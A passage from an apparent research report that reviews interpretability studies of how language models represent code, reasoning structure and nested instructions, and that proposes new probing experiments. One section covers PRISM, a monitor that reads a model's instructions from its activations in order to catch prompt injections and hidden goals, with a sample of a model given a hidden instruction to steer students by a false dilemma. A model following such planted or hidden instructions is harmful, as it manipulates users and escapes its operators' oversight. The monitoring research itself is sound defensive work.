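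The model learned in three phases. At first it guessed numbers, with 12% accuracy. It then reached 56% by favouring numbers in the first two lines, where long chains tended to start. It learned to follow chains in general only later. The first-line shortcut remained in the finished model. When the answer was on the first line, the earliest layers usually moved the number straight to the end of the program without following the chain.

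To trace the general method, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activations into the original run, one position at a time. In chains of two or three steps, a few attention heads carried the number from line to line through layers 6 to 9. One head handled both the second and third steps, which suggests the model reuses the same operation. In chains of four steps, the researchers lost track of the number after the second line, so part of the model's method remains unknown.

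They also found separate sets of directions for numbers and variable names. Swapping only these directions between programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names. This is strong causal evidence that the model binds names to values, but it isn't evidence about scope, because the programs are flat lists with no functions or blocks. A test of scope would give two functions a variable with the same name and ask for the variable's value in one of them.

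Wu and colleagues also describe earlier research that found vectors in general models that tag a name and its value as belonging together. Researchers could transplant these tags from one task to another. It is still unclear whether the tags reflect nested scopes.

Nesting also affects what a variable is for. If a loop contains `if x < best: best = x`, then `best` holds the smallest value so far. Without the "if", the same assignment makes it hold the latest value. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, represent 11 such roles. They took examples from real code and edited them to remove a variable's role. Linear probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a baseline that used only the characters in the code. In a separate test, giving the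 variables neutral names had little effect on the probes.

When the probes had to give a yes-or-no verdict, however, they still reported the removed role as present in 68% to 71% of the edited programs, so they respond to the change but would be poor at flagging it. The probes could barely tell the versions apart at the variable's own name but were right 79% to 92% of the time at the end of the statement. An auditor would have to look there, as with phrases in the artificial grammars.

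Vasson and colleagues then steered Gemma models as they wrote code. This often changed the roles of variables but tended to break the programs. When the researchers counted only changes that left a program passing its tests, the role directions had no clear advantage over random ones.

### What the code will do

A model could represent a program's syntax without representing what the program does when it runs. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) cites an earlier study in which code models encoded syntax and names well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing. Silva and colleagues probed two models as they edited real software. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached up to 0.78 for whether the current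 code parses, which depends on its syntax, and up to 0.83 for whether it passes its tests, which depends on what it does. The second result does not show that the models simulate running the code, because they can run tests as they work and the results may already be in the prompt.

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using short programs whose single-digit answers the models had to work out themselves. The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer to read the answer from the last token's activation. They also copied that activation into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers. If the model then gave the right answer, the activation held it in a form the model could use. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer became decodable an average of 10.7 layers before it became usable, or about 38% of the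 network's depth.

Some of the programs came in pairs that ran the same steps, one using a loop and the other writing out each pass as separate lines. The answer became decodable at about the same layer in both versions, but it became usable more often in the loop version. For programs that update two linked variables, Chen and colleagues copied the outputs of two late MLPs from the loop run into the written-out run. This closed 83% of the gap in the correct answer's score and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying outputs from an unrelated program closed 30% of the gap and corrected none. The shape of the code therefore affected the model's calculation even when the program's result was the same.

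Nested function calls had a much larger effect. When call depth rose from one to three, the share of programs in which the answer became usable and the model then gave it fell from 61.1% to 2.5%. Yet the probe first found the answer at about the same layer, which is surprising given the two extra levels of calls. The probe may have detected something correlated with the answer before the model had computed it. Some of these early activations did carry usable information. Chen and colleagues took cases in which the answer was decodable but the model never settled on any digit, and inserted the early activation into the last few layers. Across the six types of program tested, the model then answered 22% to 38% of these cases correctly.

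## Tree traversal and step-by-step mathematics

When a model works through a problem in writing, each step depends on earlier steps, which may not be the ones just before it. These dependencies form a structure that the text doesn't mark with brackets or indentation. Route-finding puzzles on small trees are the simplest case because the correct distance between any two steps is known.

### Finding a route

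In May 2026, researchers published H-probes, a method used to look for tree distance and depth in general models as they find routes through trees. The researchers generated 1,000 problems on complete binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two branches. The trees had one or two levels below the root, for a total of three or seven nodes, numbered at random. Each prompt included a text drawing of the tree. Half the problems asked for the shortest route between two nodes (one step), and half named three nodes to visit in order (two steps). The model could reason first, but its last line had to list every node along the route.

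The researchers recorded the activation at each node in that last line. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and kept only the top ten. In most layers, these captured about 90% of the variance. The distance probe maps the ten remaining numbers to five, so that

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖ ≈ d_tree(i, j)

The structural probe for grammar matches the squared distance instead. The depth probe is a linear regression on the same ten numbers.

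They tested three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, and three older chat models, all based on Qwen. The table gives the distance probe's mean squared error and the depth probe's correlation with true depth, each at the best layer.

| Model | Routes exactly right | Distance error | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
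| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates these scores somewhat. The distance probe was much more accurate on the two models that usually solved the task, but the depth probe was mediocre throughout. On trees three or four levels deep, some with branches missing, the distance probe still worked, while the depth probe's correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3.

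### Distance or position?

The distance probe may be detecting tokens' positions in the answer rather than their distances in the tree. Suppose the root is 5, its children are 0 and 3, and the leaves are 6 and 2 (under 0) and 4 and 1 (under 3). The route from 6 to 4 is "6 0 5 3 4", so 6 and 3 are three links apart in the tree and three places apart in the answer. These two distances are equal for every pair on a shortest route, so the probe would succeed even if the activations encoded only each token's place in the answer.

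The probe's formula makes this more likely. Without squaring, a route fits perfectly if its nodes lie at equal intervals along a straight line. A node with three neighbours can't fit perfectly, because each pair of neighbours would have to be on opposite sides of it.

One-step problems can't separate distance in the tree from position in the path, and two-step problems can do so only when the middle node is off the direct route between the other two. Going from 6 to 4 by way of 5 gives the same path as going directly, since 5 is already on the way. Going by way of 2 gives "6 0 2 0 5 3 4", which doubles back through 0, so 6 and 5 are four places apart in the path but only two links apart in the tree.

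The H-probes appendix lists how many problems of each kind the dataset contains, and the counts match what we would expect if every possible sequence of nodes were equally likely. If so, about 79% of the two-step problems double back, or roughly 39% of the whole dataset. If all pairs on the correct routes counted equally, predicting the average tree distance for each gap in position would give a mean squared error of about 0.62. The probe's error was lower on the largest reasoning model (0.40) but only slightly lower on the 7B one (0.58). The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers gave rarer distances more weight in training, but it suggests that the gap alone doesn't explain the result for the largest model.

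Routes that double back also pose a problem because they repeat nodes. The two mentions of 0 in "6 0 2 0 5 3 4" are zero links apart in the tree, but their activations could be similar just because they are the same token. The cleanest test would score only pairs of different nodes on either side of a detour, such as 6 and 5.

### Removing the probe's directions

To test whether the models used this information, the researchers took problems that a model had solved and removed the probes' six directions, five for distance and one for depth. This did more damage than removing six random directions, but about as much as removing the top principal components.

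That second comparison weakens the causal claim considerably. The researchers fitted the probes inside the top ten components, so the six directions were bound to overlap with those that carry most of the variance. Six random directions among the thousands in a model's activations carry very little, so the difference in damage may only reflect how much variance was removed. A fairer control would be six random directions from the same ten components. Some of the samples were also tiny, since the smallest chat model had solved only 13 of the problems included.

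A model may not need distance or depth to find a route. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) describes a small transformer trained on 150,000 trees, each given as a shuffled list of links. The model found the right path in 99.7% of new trees, and both correlations and interventions suggest that it works backwards from the goal. It first gathers the two ends of each link at the token for the lower node, then climbs from parent to parent. Climbing requires no choices because each node has only one parent, whereas a node can have several children. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that finding the path from root to goal therefore requires first finding the path from goal to root. A network like this stores links, and distance might be decodable only as a by-product.

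### H-probes outside the puzzles

The researchers also tried H-probes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They collected 400 written solutions from each of the two 14B models and used another language model to label which earlier steps each step relied on. They averaged the activations over the text of each step. For the reasoning model, the correlation was 0.29 for the distance probe and 0.49 for the depth probe. For the chat model, it was 0.26 and 0.52, respectively.

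These scores are higher than those of probes trained on shuffled labels, but shuffling does not rule out the effect of position. Later steps tend to be deeper because they build on earlier ones. The chat model's solutions were short, and its steps more often relied on the step just before, so a step's position alone might predict its depth quite well.

Removing the directions lowered accuracy on problems the models had originally solved by the following number of percentage points:

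| Directions removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

For the reasoning model, the gap between removing distance and removing random directions is about ten problems out of 364. Removing both depth and distance did less harm than removing distance alone, which suggests that much of this gap is noise. The effect on the chat model is too large to be explained by noise. The researchers think it reflects computation that is more fragile and more concentrated, partly because both probes did best at the same layer. They don't take it as evidence that the chat model represents hierarchy more strongly.

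The H-probes researchers also used two tree tasks from *HiBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 39,519 questions about trees, nested data files, code, formulas and academic papers. The tasks were finding the nearest common ancestor of two nodes and deciding whether a node is a leaf. The depth probe's correlation was 0.91, far higher than before, and the distance probe's was 0.37. The trees in these tasks can have up to six levels, and a wider range of depths tends to raise correlations.

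The 14B reasoning model originally answered 33 of 82 questions about common ancestors correctly. After the researchers removed the probes' directions, it still got 17 of those 33 right, compared with 24 after they removed random directions. But it also got 16 questions right that it had originally missed, so its total stayed at 33. On the leaf task, it originally scored only 2.4%. Guessing should score far higher on yes-or-no questions, so the model probably gave answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. The researchers describe all their causal results outside the synthetic trees as "supportive but exploratory".

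### From trees to dependency graphs

The steps of a mathematical solution don't usually form a tree. Consider this problem:

- Dev has twice as many apples as Ben.
- Cara has as many as Ana and Ben together.
- Ben has two more than Ana.
- Ana has three.
- How many does Cara have?

Ben has 5, so Cara has 8. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes the dependency graph of such a problem as a directed acyclic graph that records which other quantities each quantity depends on. "Directed" means that every link has a direction, and "acyclic" means that no quantity depends on itself, even indirectly. The four links in this graph are Ana → Ben, Ana → Cara, Ben → Cara and Ben → Dev.

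In a tree, each part has only one parent, but Ana's number feeds into both Ben's and Cara's. We could write the solution as the tree [Cara [Ana] [Ben [Ana]]], but this lists Ana twice, as if her number had to be worked out twice. Distance also becomes ambiguous, because Ana is one link from Cara directly and two links through Ben. The longer path better reflects the order of the work, since Ben's number must be computed before Cara's.

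### Planning a solution before writing it

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied these graphs in Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. They generated word problems with the sentences in random order and trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model only on these problems. The training solutions had up to 21 operations and computed only the quantities needed for the answer, each after the quantities it depended on. The model solved 99.5% of new problems with 21 operations and 84.3% of those with 32. Memorised templates can't explain this, because the researchers kept the test set's solution patterns out of the training data.

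The network also almost never computed a quantity it didn't need. In the example, it would give Ana's number, then Ben's, then Cara's, and leave out Dev's. To find out how it did this, the researchers trained six probes. Suppose the solution has just given the numbers for Ana and Ben:

| What the probe predicts | Correct answer at this point |
|---|---|
| Is this quantity needed for the answer? | Yes for Ana, Ben and Cara |
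| Does one quantity depend on another? | Dev's on Ana's, yes; Cara's on Dev's, no |
| Has the solution computed it yet? | Yes for Ana and Ben |
| What is its value? | 3 for Ana, 5 for Ben |
| Could the next step compute it? | Yes for Cara and Dev |
| Could the next step compute it, and is it needed? | Yes for Cara only |

Before the network had written anything, the first probe correctly classified 99.6% of quantities in problems with 21 operations and 95.5% in those with 32. A probe that always answered "no" about dependencies would be right 83% of the time, so the researchers also scored the "yes" and "no" cases separately. On the harder of their two datasets, the dependency probe was right at least 99.2% of the time when one quantity depended on another, and at least 98.5% when it didn't. It was about as accurate for quantities that had no bearing on the question, such as Dev's. Ye and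 colleagues conclude that the network works out all the dependencies before it reaches the question.

The network might also have worked out the dependency only after it was given the quantity's name. To probe for information about Dev's number, they cut the text off at the chosen point, added the name between two special markers, and read the last layer's activation at the closing marker. The whole network had therefore processed the name together with the problem text before the reading was taken. An untrained network scored much lower, so the probe didn't learn the task by itself, but this doesn't show that the trained network had stored the answer before the name was added. Nor do short solutions require a complete list in advance, since at each step the network only has to find one quantity that it needs and can already compute.

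The network's mistakes are better evidence of a plan. When the researchers replaced the question at the end of a problem with a different one, the network sometimes computed quantities it didn't need. In the largest of these problems, the probe correctly classified 92% of all quantities before the solution began, but it wrongly marked as needed 76% of the 1,566 unneeded quantities that the network went on to compute. Most of these mistakes were therefore visible before the first step. This is still a correlation, because a confusing problem could cause errors in both the probe and the network. A direct test would be to change the plan inside the network and check whether the solution changed to match.

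The plan seems to build up across layers. At early layers of a 20-layer network, the probe recognised needed quantities close to the one in the question, and it recognised more distant ones only at later layers. This pattern would be expected if the network traced dependencies backwards from the question, much as the path-finding network climbs from the goal. Extra layers also mattered more than size. On problems with 32 operations, a 20-layer network solved 87.4%, while a 4-layer network about twice its size solved 27.3%. Ye and colleagues caution that one layer may handle several steps of planning.

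### Dependency graphs in general models

A network trained on a single kind of problem is likely to learn that problem's structure. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) instead looked for dependency graphs in general models, mainly the Qwen3 family. Most of their tests used logic puzzles made up of facts, such as "Fiona is cold", and rules, such as "If someone is cold then they are green". They gave a model the facts and rules followed by a single statement from the proof, and averaged the activations over that statement. From this average, linear probes predicted the statement's depth in the graph, its longest-path distance from other statements, and which statements it was directly linked to.

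In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best around layer 25 of 40. They clearly beat baselines that used only the statement's words or the model's activations when the prompt left out the facts and rules. Those baselines could not detect whether the statement had already appeared in the prompt. The prompt contained the given facts but not the derived conclusions, so the probes may have used repetition to find where a proof starts. Repetition wouldn't help them order the derived conclusions.

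Zhong and colleagues then tried to correct the graph while Qwen3-4B was reasoning. At up to three points in its written reasoning, they adjusted the activations slightly so that the probes' predictions moved towards the true graph. They took 121 puzzles that the model had originally got wrong and ran each one three times. With three adjustments, 73 of the 363 runs reached the right answer, compared with 47 without any. On puzzles that the model had originally solved, the number of right answers hardly changed (334 against 332).

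This is more informative than deleting directions, because the adjustment was meant to improve the model's answers and did. But the researchers calculated the adjustment from the correct proof, so it may have given the model hints about which statements mattered. They compared it with no adjustment, and a random adjustment of the same size would be a useful additional control.

Even an accurate dependency graph doesn't contain the results of the steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its written reasoning. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The networks' accuracy stayed close to chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. A model could therefore have a plan for what to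 compute long before it has the answer. On easier questions, the networks could roughly predict the answer from early activations, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than reasoning done in advance.

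## Multi-part instructions: what can be read from activations

A parser can produce the correct tree for any program, but no comparable tool exists for instructions in ordinary English. Perhaps for that reason, researchers have mostly started with the simpler questions of which instructions can be read from a model's activations and which of two conflicting instructions the model will follow.

### Instruction set retrieval

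*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction set retrieval as recovering, from a model's activations, the full list of instructions, constraints, prohibitions and subgoals that are steering it. The method may use only activations from the response tokens, not the prompt. It is intended for monitoring, so that an operator can tell, for example, whether an agent that reads email has picked up an instruction that an attacker planted in a message (a prompt injection).

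A second language model acts as judge and compares the recovered list with a reference list:

coverage = reference instructions recovered / all reference instructions

hallucination rate = listed items with no support / all listed items

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a report, without the client's name and in under 200 words. The method lists "summarise the report", "stay under 200 words" and "translate it into French". It has recovered two of the three instructions, so coverage is 0.67. One of its three items has no basis, so the hallucination rate is 0.33. Gressel and colleagues combine the two scores into a reward:

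reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination rate − length penalty

The penalty is 0.15 for each item above 1.5 times the number of reference instructions, or below half that number. Three items for three instructions get no penalty, so the reward here is about 0.53. Coverage has more weight because an auditor can check a false item but gets no warning of a missing one.

Their interpreter, PRISM, is built from Qwen3.5-9B, the same model it inspects. It works in three steps:

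1. Qwen3.5-9B answers a prompt, and the system records the layer-16 activation at each of the last 128 tokens of the response.
2. A learned matrix converts each activation into the kind of vector that the model normally receives for a token of text.
3. The same model, now with a small set of extra trained weights, takes in these 128 vectors as if they were text and writes a bulleted list.

Training has two stages. In the first stage, Qwen3.5-9B listed the instructions in about 280,000 ordinary prompts, and the interpreter learned to reproduce each list from the activations. In a human check of 50 lists, 176 of the 180 items were correct. This stage rewards matching the wording of Qwen's lists, and the interpreter it produces tends to skip minor constraints or merge separate ones. In the second stage, the interpreter writes six lists for the same activations, the judge scores them, and training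 makes the lists with above-average rewards more likely. Neither stage included prompt injections or hidden goals.

The test set had four kinds of prompts, with 250 of each. The strongest competing method was Activation Oracles, which also turns activations into text. The researchers retrained it on the same model. They also gave GPT-5.5 the text of the response without the activations.

| Type of prompt | Reward: PRISM | Reward: Activation Oracles | Coverage: PRISM | Coverage: Activation Oracles | Coverage: GPT-5.5, text only |
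|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.967 | 0.892 | 0.977 | 0.898 | 0.919 |
| Role, style and format rules | 0.751 | 0.396 | 0.761 | 0.398 | 0.444 |
| Hidden goals | 0.641 | 0.417 | 0.646 | 0.417 | 0.461 |
| Prompt injections | 0.658 | 0.423 | 0.685 | 0.429 | 0.536 |
| Average | 0.754 | 0.532 | 0.767 | 0.536 | 0.590 |

The second training stage raised the average reward from 0.653 to 0.754. The judge that supplied the training rewards also graded the test, so PRISM might have learned that judge's preferences. When GPT-5.5 regraded the same lists, PRISM's coverage fell slightly, to 0.735, and it still scored higher than Activation Oracles.

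Coverage was nearly perfect for simple requests, most of which contain a single task, and much lower for prompts with several constraints. This suggests that longer lists of instructions are harder to recover, but the four sets also differ in source and in the kind of instruction. Adding instructions one at a time to the same prompts would show how much the number of instructions affects coverage.

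### How much the response gives away

A response often makes the model's instructions obvious. In one published example, the model has a hidden instruction to push students towards a fast-track course by presenting a false dilemma. Its response offers the student "two realistic options", so a reader could guess the instruction without access to activations.

The text-only baseline, GPT-5.5, measures this effect, but its average reward of 0.361 understates how many instructions it found. On simple requests, its coverage was 0.919 but its reward was only 0.396. It listed no unsupported items, so the whole gap comes from the length penalty for writing too many bullets. Coverage is the fairer comparison, and on coverage GPT-5.5 beat Activation Oracles and trailed PRISM by about 18 percentage points.

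Even that gap may not all come from the activations, because PRISM had learned from 280,000 examples which instructions tend to occur together and how the reference lists divide them. A closer control would be to train Qwen3.5-9B on the same lists, using the text of each response instead of its activations.

Gressel and colleagues also recorded the activations again for the same responses, this time stopping the response tokens from attending to the prompt. Average coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538, close to the text-only score. It fell by about half for hidden goals (0.646 to 0.328) but only slightly for simple requests (0.977 to 0.930). This is what one would expect if the activations carry information from the prompt that the words of the response don't reveal.

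In another test, they replaced the user's message with a neutral placeholder and kept the system message, where developers put their own instructions. Coverage for the prompts with hidden goals fell to 0.227, lower than when the response could not draw on the prompt at all, even though those goals are in the system message and should have remained readable. Some of the loss in both tests therefore probably comes from giving the interpreter activations unlike those it was trained on. The researchers treat these results as checks of robustness, not as a clean separation of the two sources.

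### Present, but not necessarily steering

The definition of instruction set retrieval refers to instructions that are steering the model, but the reference lists come from the prompt, so they include instructions whether or not the model followed them.

The difference is clearest when the model refuses. Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 harmful prompts from one public benchmark and with 9 of 300 deceptive prompts from another. PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions in the first set and 87.1% in the second. Refusals often mention the refused request, which may have helped. Recovering refused instructions is useful for detecting attacks, since an operator would want to know about an injection that failed. But an auditor can't infer that the model is about to act on an instruction just because PRISM lists it. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this and propose new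 labels for whether the model followed, refused or ignored each instruction.

The lists are also flat. The office instruction from the start of this report would become something like "summarise the report", "remove client names", "ask for approval unless the client is public" and "stay under 200 words". An item can include its own condition, as the third does, but the list doesn't show that the request for approval also depends on the report naming a client. All three trees that fit the clauses could produce this list.

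The scoring would rarely expose such a mistake. The judge can give an item half credit for coverage if it gets an important detail wrong. But the judge is instructed not to count an item with the wrong scope as a hallucination, as long as the prompt or response contains a constraint of the same type. An item that merges two instructions can earn full credit for both. A high score therefore shows that the activations reveal many of the clauses, but not whether they reveal how the clauses are related.

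### When the system and the user disagree

Experiments on conflicting instructions record which instruction the model obeyed, unlike PRISM's reference lists. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in English and answering in Spanish. They put one instruction from each pair in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. A program checked which instruction each response followed.

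When given only one instruction of a pair, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. When given both, they followed the system message in 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96% of responses. The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message to test whether models treat an instruction differently because it is in the system message. Three models followed an instruction more often when it was in the system message, three followed it less often, and two showed almost no difference.

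A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which side of an instruction conflict would win with 97% accuracy. A baseline classifier given only the identity of the conflict, the wording of each message and which side had which instruction reached 80%. Similar probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b beat their baselines by 20 and 16 percentage points, respectively.

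The 80% baseline may be too weak, because its classifier adds up a separate contribution from each feature and can't represent outcomes that depend on the combination of conflict and arrangement. For example, if a model prefers English to Spanish whoever asks for it, the system wins when it asks for English and loses when it asks for Spanish. A classifier that could represent such combinations might close part of the gap. The probes also transferred poorly. On Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of conflict averaged 50% on the others, no better than guessing, so they had not found a general signal that the system will win.

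*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) is another case where a simple baseline explains much of the probes' accuracy. The probes predicted which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a dish, but did only modestly better than a baseline that always predicted the model's more common choice for each ingredient. That baseline was right 77.4% of the time, since the model avoided heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19%.

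To test whether the model uses what probes detect, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of four conflicts and added the average of the four directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 12. Among coherent responses, the share that followed the system's instruction rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%. A direction that predicts a choice very well can therefore have little effect on it, presumably because later layers respond to something else that varies along with that direction.

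It's less clear that the successful direction represents authority. In the conflicts over list style and opening word, steering worked whichever instruction was in the system message. In the conflict between JSON (a data format) and plain English, steering worked when the system message specified plain English but not when it specified JSON. A direction that only discouraged JSON would have the same effect. Some successes are also doubtful. One steered response used the future tense instead of the past, and the checking program counted it as the present tense that the system message specified.

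### Ranking is not nesting

In each of these conflicts, the model only has to prioritize one of two complete instructions, neither of which contains the other. A single number per instruction would be enough to rank them. The office instruction has no such conflict, and ranking its clauses would not show what "unless the client is public" applies to.

The two can interact, however. Suppose a system message says "Reply in English unless the customer writes in Spanish", and a customer writes in Spanish and asks for a reply in Spanish. If the model attaches the exception correctly, the instructions don't conflict. If it loses the exception, they appear to conflict, and the more reliably the model puts the system message first, the more reliably it will reply in English, which is wrong here. A probe for rank could still be perfectly accurate when the model makes this mistake.

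### A single condition

No published study seems to have probed a model's activations for scope or nesting inside an instruction. The closest study, *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026), used activation patching to study rules with one condition. A typical prompt contains the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. The study covers Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in six languages.

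To answer, a model must work out whether the condition holds and then choose the matching word. With a fixed rule, these always go together, so an activation that carries one is hard to tell from an activation that carries the other. The researchers separated them by swapping the two words in some of the rules. Suppose the original run has the rule above and the number 7, so the answer is "dog". They replace the activation at the last token with one from another prompt:

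| Prompt that supplies the activation | Answer if it carries the condition | Answer if it carries the word |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number 3 | cat | cat |
| Words swapped, number 7 | dog | cat |
| Words swapped, number 3 | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, activations from layers 20 to 22 of 34 produced the middle column almost every time, and those from layer 23 onwards produced the last column. The model therefore computes whether the condition holds before it selects the word. Patching at the number worked best at layers 14 and 15, which suggests that the model evaluates the condition there and then moves the result to the last token. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, a layer near the middle met the researchers' criteria for carrying only the condition. The exception narrowly failed because of how they had chosen the layer.

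Thavarasa and Sukumar then looked for the link between the condition and the word. They found directions that switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly but almost never switched "fox" and "owl". These directions therefore seem tied to particular words rather than to a general step that connects a condition to an action.

This is good causal evidence that models represent whether a condition holds before they act on it, and an auditor could use that. But we can learn little from it about scope, because each prompt has only one condition, which governs the whole answer, so the model never has to work out what the condition applies to. The researchers also could not isolate the link from condition to action, which matters most for scope.

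### The missing experiment: same clauses, different scope

A direct test would compare instructions that have the same clauses but different trees:

- If the report names a client, add a warning and number the pages.
- If the report names a client, add a warning. Number the pages.

The condition covers both actions in the first version (wide scope) and only the warning in the second (narrow scope). Both versions require the same actions when the report names a client. When it doesn't, a model following the narrow version should still number the pages, while one following the wide version should do neither. In the tree, numbering the pages is one link from the condition under wide scope and two under narrow scope. It is two links from the warning under wide scope and three under narrow scope. The warning is one link from the condition in both versions.

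This pair is not enough by itself, because a probe could succeed just by detecting the full stop. The word "and" also makes the first version longer and shifts the position of everything after it. Both problems disappear if the prompt first explains what the punctuation means. One explanation would be "a comma keeps the next action under the condition, and a semicolon does not", and the other would swap the words "comma" and "semicolon". The instruction would then read "If the report names a client: add a warning, number the pages", with either a comma or a semicolon between the actions.

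| A comma means | Mark between the actions | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| still under the condition | comma | wide |
| still under the condition | semicolon | narrow |
| no longer under the condition | comma | narrow |
| no longer under the condition | semicolon | wide |

Each explanation and each mark appears equally often with each scope, so neither predicts the scope on its own. Shalev Merin found that almost any token leaves a trace in later activations, but with this balance a linear probe can't work out the scope from separate traces of the explanation and the mark. If the probe succeeds on new clauses, the model has probably combined the two. The actions should be unrelated to the condition and swap places across prompts, so that general knowledge about offices doesn't help.

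Researchers should read activations at the end of the instruction, because the comma or semicolon comes only after "add a warning". Before interpreting any probe, they should also check that the model follows the instructions correctly, as Thavarasa and Sukumar did by requiring at least 85% accuracy.

When conditions are nested more deeply, an action can attach to more places. In "If the report names a client, add a warning, and if it is overdue, email the manager and number the pages", numbering the pages could depend on the report being overdue, only on the client condition, or on neither. Two reports are enough to distinguish these readings. If a report names a client but isn't overdue, its pages stay unnumbered only if numbering depends on the overdue condition. If a report names no client, its pages are numbered only if numbering depends on neither condition.

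A probe that detects the tree structure of instructions should work on three or four levels of nesting after training on one or two. The shallow and deep prompts should have the same number of conditions and actions, with the shallow ones listing their conditions one after another, so that the probe can't infer depth from length. Researchers should also swap the two conditions, which changes which one governs the last action but leaves every depth the same, so a probe that only counts nesting levels would fail.

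Patching would then show whether the model uses what the probe finds. If the instruction comes before the report, the activations at the end of the instruction can't yet encode whether the report names a client. Researchers would start with a run in which the scope is narrow and the report names no client, so the model numbers the pages and adds no warning. They would then replace the activations at the end of the instruction with those from a wide-scope prompt. If these activations encode the scope and the model uses it, the model should stop numbering the pages, still add no warning, and still obey an unrelated limit of 200 words.

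As a control, the replacement activations could come from a prompt that has both the other explanation and the other mark, and therefore also has narrow scope. This patch should change nothing. If the activations carried only the mark or only the explanation, the patch would reverse the scope and the numbering would stop. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) used a similar control for grammar. It replaced the activation at a sentence's main verb with one from a verb that takes a different kind of clause, leaving the text unchanged. In 11 of 13 models, the distance that a probe measured across the clause boundary shifted as predicted. Exchanging verbs that take the same kind of clause had smaller and inconsistent effects. The experiment measured only the probe's readings, but a test of scope should also measure what the model does.

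Patching a single token might miss the scope, because information moves between tokens across layers. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the model had to complete a passive sentence with the subject of an earlier active one. Patching worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in later ones. When the model is about to number the pages, the final token may already hold the decision instead of the scope.

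Patching from a wide-scope run whose report does name a client would separate these two. The model numbers the pages in that run, so copying its decision into the narrow-scope run would change nothing, while copying its scope should stop the numbering. The patch should also work on actions that were not used to choose the layer and token, because the word-switching directions in *Test, then Route* failed that kind of test.

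If no patch had an effect and the model still followed the instructions, it might be attending back to the explanation and punctuation only when it reaches each action. Blocking attention from the response to those tokens would test this, as Sharma and colleagues did with brackets.

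## Following instructions with nested conditions

Benchmarks measure how often models follow instructions with nested conditions, but not what happens in the models' activations. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model failed to represent an instruction's structure, because a model can represent the structure correctly and still fail to follow the instruction.

### How ComplexBench combines constraints

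Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) introduced ComplexBench in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. Its 1,150 hand-written instructions combine constraints in three basic ways, which can nest inside one another.

| Type | How the constraints combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| And | All apply at once | Summarise the news in bullet points and within 100 words |
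| Chain | Tasks follow in order | Give the year of the "Mona Lisa", then its background, then its impact |
| Selection | A condition picks the branch | Describe the painting in English if it contains an animal, otherwise in Chinese |
| Nested | One type sits inside another | If a user's comment is negative, find the reason, then respond according to whether the product is to blame |

The office instruction is a nested Selection, since "unless the client is public" matters only if the report names a client. Wen and colleagues examined a sample of 600 requests to a large chat service and found that everyday requests were mostly simple, while business and research requests had more conditions and nesting.

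To score a response, GPT-4 answers a list of yes-or-no questions about it, with help from code for things like word counts. Some questions depend on others. In a Chain, every question about a task depends on those about the task before it. In a Selection, every question about a branch depends on whether the model chose the right branch. If r_q is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the final result for question q is

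r′_q = r_q × (the product of r_p over every question p that q depends on)

The "Mona Lisa" contains no animal, so the description should be in Chinese. Even an excellent description in English gets no credit for the branch's other requirements. A model's score is the percentage of all questions that still count as "yes".

### Scores by type

These are the scores of three of the 15 models in the 2024 study, in per cent:

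| Type and nesting depth | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 88.1 | 85.8 | 84.5 |
| Chain, all depths | 76.6 | 73.3 | 64.4 |
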